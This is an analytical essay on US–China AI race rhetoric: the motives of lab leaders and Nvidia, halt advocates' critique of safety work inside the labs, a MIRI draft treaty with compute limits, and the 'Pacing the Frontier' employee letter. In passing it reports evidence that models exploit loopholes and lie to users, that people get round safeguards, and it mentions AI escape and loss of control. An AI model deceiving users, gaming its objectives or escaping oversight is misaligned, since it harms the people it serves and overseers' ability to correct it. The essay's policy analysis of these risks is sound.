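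But business interest doesn't easily explain why Amodei would offer such a power to a government that had just blacklisted his company. That same month, the Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended all customers' access until the government lifted them. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns that tighter rules in the West could let competitors elsewhere move faster. The company therefore has business reasons both to support and to oppose tighter rules, and Amodei's proposal goes further than it would need to if the only aim were to keep out small competitors.

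Karpf predicts that Amodei would change his proposals if Congress wrote a rule that hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI or Google. Such a rule would be a harder test of Amodei's commitment to those proposals, but Congress has not written one so far.

Aschenbrenner's worries about foreign spies predate his fund. If his account of his dismissal is right, he also lost his job for raising the alarm. This would pass the first two tests, but OpenAI disputes his account, so the dismissal is only weak evidence that he was punished for speaking up.

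Even his own account supports only part of what he later wrote. A person can think OpenAI has terrible security without thinking the United States must build superintelligence first. He was already starting an investment firm when he published that larger claim.

Aschenbrenner's fund might also be a result of his beliefs. Someone who expected superintelligence by 2030 would want to own chipmakers and power companies, and Aschenbrenner's bets were large enough to nearly ruin the fund. The bets are good evidence that he believes in an AI boom, but the same investments would make sense to someone who thought China was irrelevant.

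OpenAI's 2025 submission does worse on all three tests. Altman's warnings about China go back to 2017, but they came with a request for billions of dollars. There is no sign that OpenAI gave anything up by making the submission, and its main requests are ones that any AI company would like. OpenAI's behaviour therefore gives outsiders no particular reason to think the submission was sincere, though it doesn't show that it was insincere.

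### Interests on the other side

Nvidia had an obvious reason to oppose export controls, since looser controls would presumably let it sell more to China. Customers based in China brought it $7.9 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, or about 8% of its revenue, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Those sales came after Huang, its chief executive until November, had helped persuade the Trump administration to let the company sell chips to China again.

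Huang argued that the controls would strengthen Chinese competitors, and said of the Chinese that "they're not our enemies", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*. He also said that anyone who cares about AI safety must open a dialogue with China. Jeffrey Ding, who doesn't sell chips, makes similar points about chips and cooperation, so Huang's interest in selling them is not enough reason to dismiss the argument.

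Nvidia also owns part of Anthropic, which lobbies against Nvidia's chip exports. Nvidia was one of seven companies that invested a combined $26 billion in Anthropic alongside the share sale. Anthropic's lobbying annoys an important supplier, which is slight evidence that Anthropic is sincere. The evidence would be stronger if chip controls didn't also help Anthropic.

Advocates of a halt have interests too. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and the Future of Life Institute would find it harder to raise money if people stopped worrying about AI. The sums are tiny compared with $150 billion, but people can care as much about their reputation as about money, and someone who has predicted disaster for twenty years would be embarrassed to turn out wrong.

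### What a motive can show

A speaker's motive affects how much weight their word deserves. Suppose an independent expert would endorse chip controls 80% of the time if they work and 20% of the time if they don't. A listener who thinks there is a 50% chance that the controls work should raise that estimate to 80% after hearing the expert endorse them. Now suppose an executive who profits from the controls would endorse them 95% of the time if they work and 90% of the time if they don't. His endorsement should raise the same listener's estimate from 50% to only about 51%.

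The executive's motive makes his opinion almost worthless as evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to put the chance that export controls work below 50%. A critic who wants to argue for a lower figure needs evidence that the controls fail. Accusing Amodei of wanting to sell shares, or Huang of wanting to sell chips, doesn't show whether the controls work.

A company's interest in a claim is also much less of a reason to doubt it when other people can check it. Anthropic has an interest in saying that Huawei makes few chips, but McGuire and Epoch AI reached similar estimates by different methods, so readers don't have to trust Anthropic. Its claim about how much Chinese labs depend on distillation deserves more suspicion, because much of the evidence is in the company's own records.

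Knowing a speaker's motives helps in deciding where to look for omissions. Chhabra gave the Senate a one-sided account of misalignment, as one would expect given his interest. Even if everything he said about Chinese models was true, senators could have come away thinking that the danger lay mainly in China.

The claim that Anthropic would use a lead carefully is the hardest to check. It depends on decisions that a few people haven't yet made, and those people would become much richer if the public believed the claim. The METR researchers who have worked inside the company since October could eventually provide better evidence, if they are free to publish what they find.

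## The charge that inside safety work feeds the race

Halt advocates think many safety researchers make the race worse, even if they own no shares in AI companies. In their view, people who work on safety inside the labs, or who made their names there, give a dangerous project a respectable purpose, such as beating China.

### What the halt advocates say

The charge rests on the claim that building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes this as the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. If that is true, it hardly matters how careful the builder is, or whether the builder is American or Chinese. The care that insiders promise would then do very little to prevent the disaster, while the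 money and talent that the promise attracts would bring it closer.

Halt advocates who replied to Aschenbrenner in 2024 credited him with taking superintelligence seriously, but complained that he treated it as an exciting new weapon that one country could win with. They saw it as closer to a doomsday device. One of them extended the charge from essays about China to technical research, saying that alignment researchers as a group had so far mainly brought AGI nearer, either by advancing the technology or by giving companies a justification for competing harder.

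Tegmark objects to what he sees as excuses from the camp he calls "race to superintelligence safely". People in this camp argue that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country had better build it first. He thinks the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 call for a prohibition, separated this camp from the people who don't want to race. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Tegmark says he invited the heads of all the American frontier companies to sign the 2025 statement, but none did.

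The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that people at the labs generally don't believe stopping is possible, and added, "I think that's the mistake", according to openparliament.ca. He said the place to intervene was chips, because nobody could keep up the present pace without huge numbers of them and the electricity to run them.

The charge consists of five claims: safety insiders talk up a race with China; they do so because of where they work; their reputation for caution gives their words more weight than a defence contractor's would have; this talk speeds up development or makes a halt less likely; and the harm exceeds whatever good their safety work does. Someone could accept the first claim without accepting the others.

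### A halt that assumes cheating

The insiders' favourite objection to a halt is that China wouldn't stop. The campaign group PauseAI answers on its website that it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. Scott Alexander quotes this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

Scher and his co-authors, who work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted such a treaty. They assume that the United States and China will distrust each other and suspect each other of hiding chips. The two countries would start as the only members of the council in charge, and each would run its own checks on the other. The limits on training depend on how many arithmetic operations a company uses:

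| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Unrestricted |

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, so the ban would prohibit training another model like R1, which came out in January 2025. People could keep using existing models.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building. An H100 working at half its peak speed does roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about four years to reach the upper limit. Someone who cheated by hiding a few racks would therefore make little progress, at least with the algorithms of 2025.

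Better algorithms would weaken a limit on the size of training runs. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the limit could achieve what would take about 80 times as many operations today. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence, although they say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, few enough for inspectors to interview them and for whistleblowers to make a difference.

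They agree with Amodei that the United States would achieve little by pausing alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the two countries might last a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. On his fear of dictatorship, they accept that inspectors who track chips and researchers could abuse their powers, but warn that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

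Aschenbrenner's objection about breakout still partly applies. Because the treaty leaves the data centres standing, a government that threw out the inspectors could start training quite soon. The drafters concede this, and say that if countries dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version because it preserves the benefits of existing AI and seems more politically achievable. Members would first use diplomacy and sanctions to stop a country that cheated, and could then disrupt its project by other means. The treaty therefore relies partly on the kind of threat that Hendrycks and his co-authors think already restrains the great powers.

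Verification is another weak point. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that no technology for verifying how a rival uses its chips is mature, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide are working on it. They want tools that would let one government check another's computing without seeing its secrets.

A halt would be harder to agree on than pacing but probably easier to check. On-site inspectors could verify a halt as long as they could tell whether the chips were running an old model or training a new one. Under pacing, they would also have to distinguish permitted research from forbidden research in data centres that do both. Fist and his co-authors, who are unsure whether even pacing would do more good than harm, warn that without better tools it could become "a euphemism for pausing".

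Scher and colleagues admit that the political will to halt does not exist. As of mid-2025, they thought neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. That would be an obstacle even if no insider had written about China. They also describe the developers who fear catastrophe as stuck in a "collective action problem". Their example is Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. On this account, race talk looks more like a result of the race than a cause of it. Halt advocates can still argue that race talk makes the problem harder to solve, but they need separate evidence.

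### What lab employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing down.

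Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the letter's signatories wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures.

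Amodei signed the open letter, as did four other Anthropic co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces an estimate of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
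| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

That day a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved the signatures and 70 public comments under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. Most of the comments don't mention China. Several describe a race as a danger. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought that American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that the greater threat was an arms race with China, in which both sides would take terrible risks with safety. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wrote that China had shown a desire to cooperate on safety and that America should accept.

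Some insiders sound much like the halt advocates. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, feared that in a race to the bottom "no nation will win, and we will all lose together", and thought the world might urgently need an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

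Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, took a position closer to that of the famous essays. He supported the letter but wanted the United States to "maintain its edge in AI" and not slow down while its competitors kept going. Even he thought that any serious attempt to gain time would have to be international and enforceable.

Not all safety insiders, therefore, use national-race rhetoric. Aschenbrenner and Amodei do, and so do Anthropic's official papers, but the signatories include the heads of safety or alignment teams at several labs, and they asked for a way to slow everyone down. Like Amodei, they believe that stopping alone is too risky for anyone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described this as the industry's common predicament. The belief can lead someone to demand either a bigger American lead or an agreement.

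The letter is limited evidence because it is a petition, not a survey. On those rough figures, about 96% of the staff of the three biggest employers had not signed by the first evening, and nobody knows how many of them disagreed, were afraid to sign or hadn't heard of it. The signatories also disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer, a scientist at Google, thought careless pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

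Signatories could still talk about a race. Willison reports that at about the same time, Amodei was warning that authoritarian governments might build AI models "more powerful than those built by the US". Later that summer Anthropic called for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible", in a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress. Halt advocates see a company that asks for a slowdown while still arguing for acceleration. Anthropic could answer that it wants everybody to slow down, including China, and wants to be ahead if China refuses.

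Nate Soares went through the letter clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". The signatories begin by saying that AI could create a much better future but this "is not guaranteed". Soares compared them to engineers who promise that a bridge will improve commutes when they can't agree whether its chance of collapse is 2% or more than 90%. He also thought they had chosen the phrase "emerging risks" so that ordinary readers would think of hacking incidents while the signatories meant something far worse. Mowshowitz accepts that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous but defends it because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures, and he thinks the number and seniority of the signatories were the point.

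### Does working at a lab make people hawkish?

The careers of the three main insiders don't show that safety work inside AI labs feeds the race. Aschenbrenner published his case for an American victory after OpenAI dismissed him. Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same month as Aschenbrenner and later recommended a treaty. Amodei runs a lab, but Matt Pottinger, who wrote an article with him about beating China, came from the White House.

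To show that working at a lab leads people to use race rhetoric, one would need to compare people who held similar views about China and AI before some of them joined a lab. Otherwise, the halt advocates could be seeing the effect of who joins and who leaves. The claim is more plausible for chief executives. An ordinary researcher can want a halt and keep doing the same job for now, but the head of a frontier company has to explain to staff, investors and officials why the company should exist, and China is a convenient explanation.

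The evidence is better that working at a lab discourages people from speaking openly. Of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, 267, nearly a quarter, had signed anonymously, even though the letter was so mild that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Tegmark says an employee of a top company told him he would have signed the 2025 statement if he hadn't feared it would hurt his career.

If this is common, the public hears about the race from a few prominent people and little from their colleagues who disagree. Halt advocates could reasonably complain about that, but their complaint would be about who gets to speak for AI safety. Essays by a few famous men are poor evidence about what safety research does.

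### Whose word carries weight

The charge also holds only if officials listen to safety-minded people more than to anyone else. A week after the letter, the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) and mentioned "serious warnings from the people building" AI systems. Insiders' words therefore carried some weight with at least one politician, but he seems to have been impressed that they build the systems, which would be equally true of engineers who aren't safety-minded. He also cited the recent hacking incidents.

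Gottheimer was responding to a warning, so his response doesn't show that insiders' claims about China also carry extra weight. To test that directly, researchers could give officials the same argument for racing from a safety researcher and from a defence contractor, and compare how many minds each changed.

A reputation for safety is a disadvantage in parts of Washington. Alexander complains that people who fear losing to China call supporters of safety regulation "traitors" for even considering it. Six weeks after more than 1,200 lab employees asked for a way to slow down, the treasury secretary was still saying that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

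Safety-minded people may therefore be most persuasive when they say what officials already want to hear. If so, advocates of a halt have a point, because the warnings would have less effect than the talk of a race, even when both come from the same person. Bessent's remark and the vice-president's answer about *AI 2027* fit this pattern, but two cases don't establish it. Neither man needed an insider to tell him about competition with China.

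Influence doesn't have to depend on reputation. Alexander mentions a Washington Examiner article that held "effective altruists" in Washington responsible for some of the strongest bills to preserve American supremacy in AI, under both the Biden and Trump administrations. He presents this as something to be proud of, but a halt advocate could use it as evidence that inside safety work feeds the race. It would, however, show the effect of skilled lobbying for chip controls more than that of a trusted name.

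### What safety work does to the pace

Technical safety work could speed up the race even if nobody doing it mentioned China. Customers prefer a model that follows instructions and doesn't embarrass them, and labs use the revenue to buy more chips. Mowshowitz, who is not opposed to safety teams, thinks the labs greatly underinvest in alignment and that more of it would be "selfishly good" for them because it would increase adoption and sales.

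Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote beside his signature that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". The main disagreement about their work is over what would happen if they stopped. Halt advocates expect that a company would have to delay its next model, while defenders of inside work expect that it would release the model anyway, with more dangerous flaws. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 give some support to the halt advocates, since both companies held back work when their safeguards failed. But the pauses were short and followed public scandals, and a company with no safety staff might not have noticed the failures.

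Nobody has measured how much inside safety work speeds up AI or how much danger it removes, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose safety staff bring superintelligence forward by a year but cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 20%. Without them, governments would have an extra year to agree on a halt. Assuming a halt would prevent the catastrophe, the staff do more harm than good only if the chance of governments agreeing to a halt in that year was more than one in three.

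Now suppose that the danger is nearly certain and the staff cut it only from 95% to 94%. Their work is then harmful if the extra year had just over a 1% chance of producing a halt. So two people can agree about everything that happens inside the labs and still disagree about whether a safety researcher should work there, because one thinks alignment is difficult and the other thinks it is close to hopeless.

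Scher and colleagues expect little from safety work inside the labs. The labs hope to automate alignment research, which was the aim of OpenAI's disbanded superalignment team and is a focus of Anthropic's alignment science team. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI system capable of solving the alignment problem may not be safe to rely on, and they say that no company has published a detailed plan. They allow that the approach might work if the companies were much more cautious, but they would not risk the world on it.

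This argument has become harder to assess since Scher and colleagues made it in 2025. Alex Cloud, who works at Anthropic, wrote in his comment on the letter that a year earlier he wrote his own code, and that he now gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs experiments for him. Another observer, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used to think that slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers. He now thinks an extra six months might decide how things turn out. If he is right, both inside safety work and a delay are worth more than Scher and colleagues assumed.

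The halt advocates also depend on inside work for evidence. Scher and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among other sources, to show that models exploit loopholes and lie to users. They cite a paper by Perez, the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and others to show that people can easily get round safeguards. A government that isn't yet worried enough to stop would need more evidence of this kind, and much of it comes from models that outsiders can't use.

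Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks such evidence could sway Beijing too. The Center for American Progress quotes her as saying that a huge way to influence China is to "honestly show what we're observing and what we're doing about it". She called the attack on Hugging Face the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control could look like. Amodei expects Beijing to come to terms because it is losing, whereas Toner hopes to persuade it with information that an insider can supply without saying who is ahead.

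Halt advocates could reply that evidence doesn't have to come from employees who also help sell the product. Fist and colleagues, for example, want the American government to place its own experts inside frontier companies. Until a government does this on a large scale, outsiders would know less about the danger they want to stop if safety staff resigned en masse.

### The price of safety in a race

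Alexander's 2025 essay is the fullest defence of the safety movement against people who think it will hand victory to China. He accepted the idea of a race for the sake of argument and divided it into computing power, models and applications. By his count, America had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. He expected China to stay a little behind in models and to compete by adopting AI faster in factories, robots and weapons.

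He then estimated the cost of the safety rules people were proposing, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mostly require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether a model could help cause mass casualties. He estimated that two nonprofits doing similar tests had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million, so he allowed $25 million for a company. That is at most 0.1% of the cost of a training run of at least $25 billion. Lab employees told him that delay and complexity would bring the figure closer to 1%. He added another 1% for the next round of demands. The combined 2% would reduce the American advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

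If a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years, and each doubling adds the same amount of time, losing 2% of computing power shortens the lead by about three to six days. Alexander compares this with selling China advanced chips, which by the projection he cites would have cut America's advantage to about twofold. On the same scale, that would leave a lead of only four to seven months. An official who cares about the race should therefore worry much more about chip sales than about safety tests, but Alexander points out that David Sacks did the reverse.

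This is a strong argument against the hawks. It is a much weaker answer to the halt advocates, because the rules cause little delay only while they are modest. Alexander allows that regulation might one day slow American AI substantially, perhaps just as China solved its chip shortage, and that fear of China would then be a relevant objection. A halt would go far beyond that point. Amodei's proposed speed limit of 60 to 90 days could also cause a much longer delay than the few days Alexander estimated, so the insiders can no longer defend all their proposals by saying they would barely slow American AI.

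Alexander also writes that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China", because anyone who understands superintelligence will be reluctant to let dictators have it. This is plainly the attitude that halt advocates object to. Yet he later helped write Plan A, in which the two countries agree that neither will win. He seems to have thought that a race was bad, that losing it would be worse, and that a verified agreement was better than either.

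A related defence is that hawkish language helped get safety concerns heard. Safety and competition with China do overlap. Alexander notes that securing a data centre helps prevent both an AI's escape and Chinese spying, and he calls SB 53 the strictest AI cybersecurity law. But SB 53 came out of California's safety movement, so it doesn't show that anybody needed to mention China to pass it. Fist and colleagues propose a longer American lead together with verification research and diplomacy, which might interest officials who would ignore diplomacy alone. But those officials could pursue the longer lead and ignore the other proposals.

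### Chip controls and a later halt

The insiders' best practical defence is that controls on chips could help to enforce a halt. Alexander argues that tags which let governments track where chips are and how companies use them would be a key technology for monitoring an international pause, and would also help to stop smuggling to China. Scher and colleagues would use export controls against countries that refused to join the treaty. Keeping chips out of unmonitored data centres now would also leave fewer for inspectors to find later. So an insider who campaigns for chip tracking to beat China may be helping to develop some of the tools needed to enforce a halt.

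Controls can also make a treaty harder to verify. Like Plan A, the MIRI treaty relies on inspectors watching the few factories that make advanced chips. If American controls push China to build a separate chip industry, there will be more factories to watch, and China will have grown used to keeping them secret. Alexander thinks China would pursue self-sufficiency anyway, because it doesn't want to depend on anyone. If he is right, the controls do little extra harm to a future treaty and give negotiators some more time to reach one.

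The purpose of the controls also matters. The halt advocates want America and China to restrict chips together and accept inspectors in their own data centres. Amodei and Chhabra want America and its allies to restrict China's access to chips while American companies keep building. Both plans could use the same tracking technology. But after years under the controls, a Chinese official would have good reason to ask whether a halt treaty was a way to make them permanent. The drafters would have to show that the rules bound American companies just as tightly.
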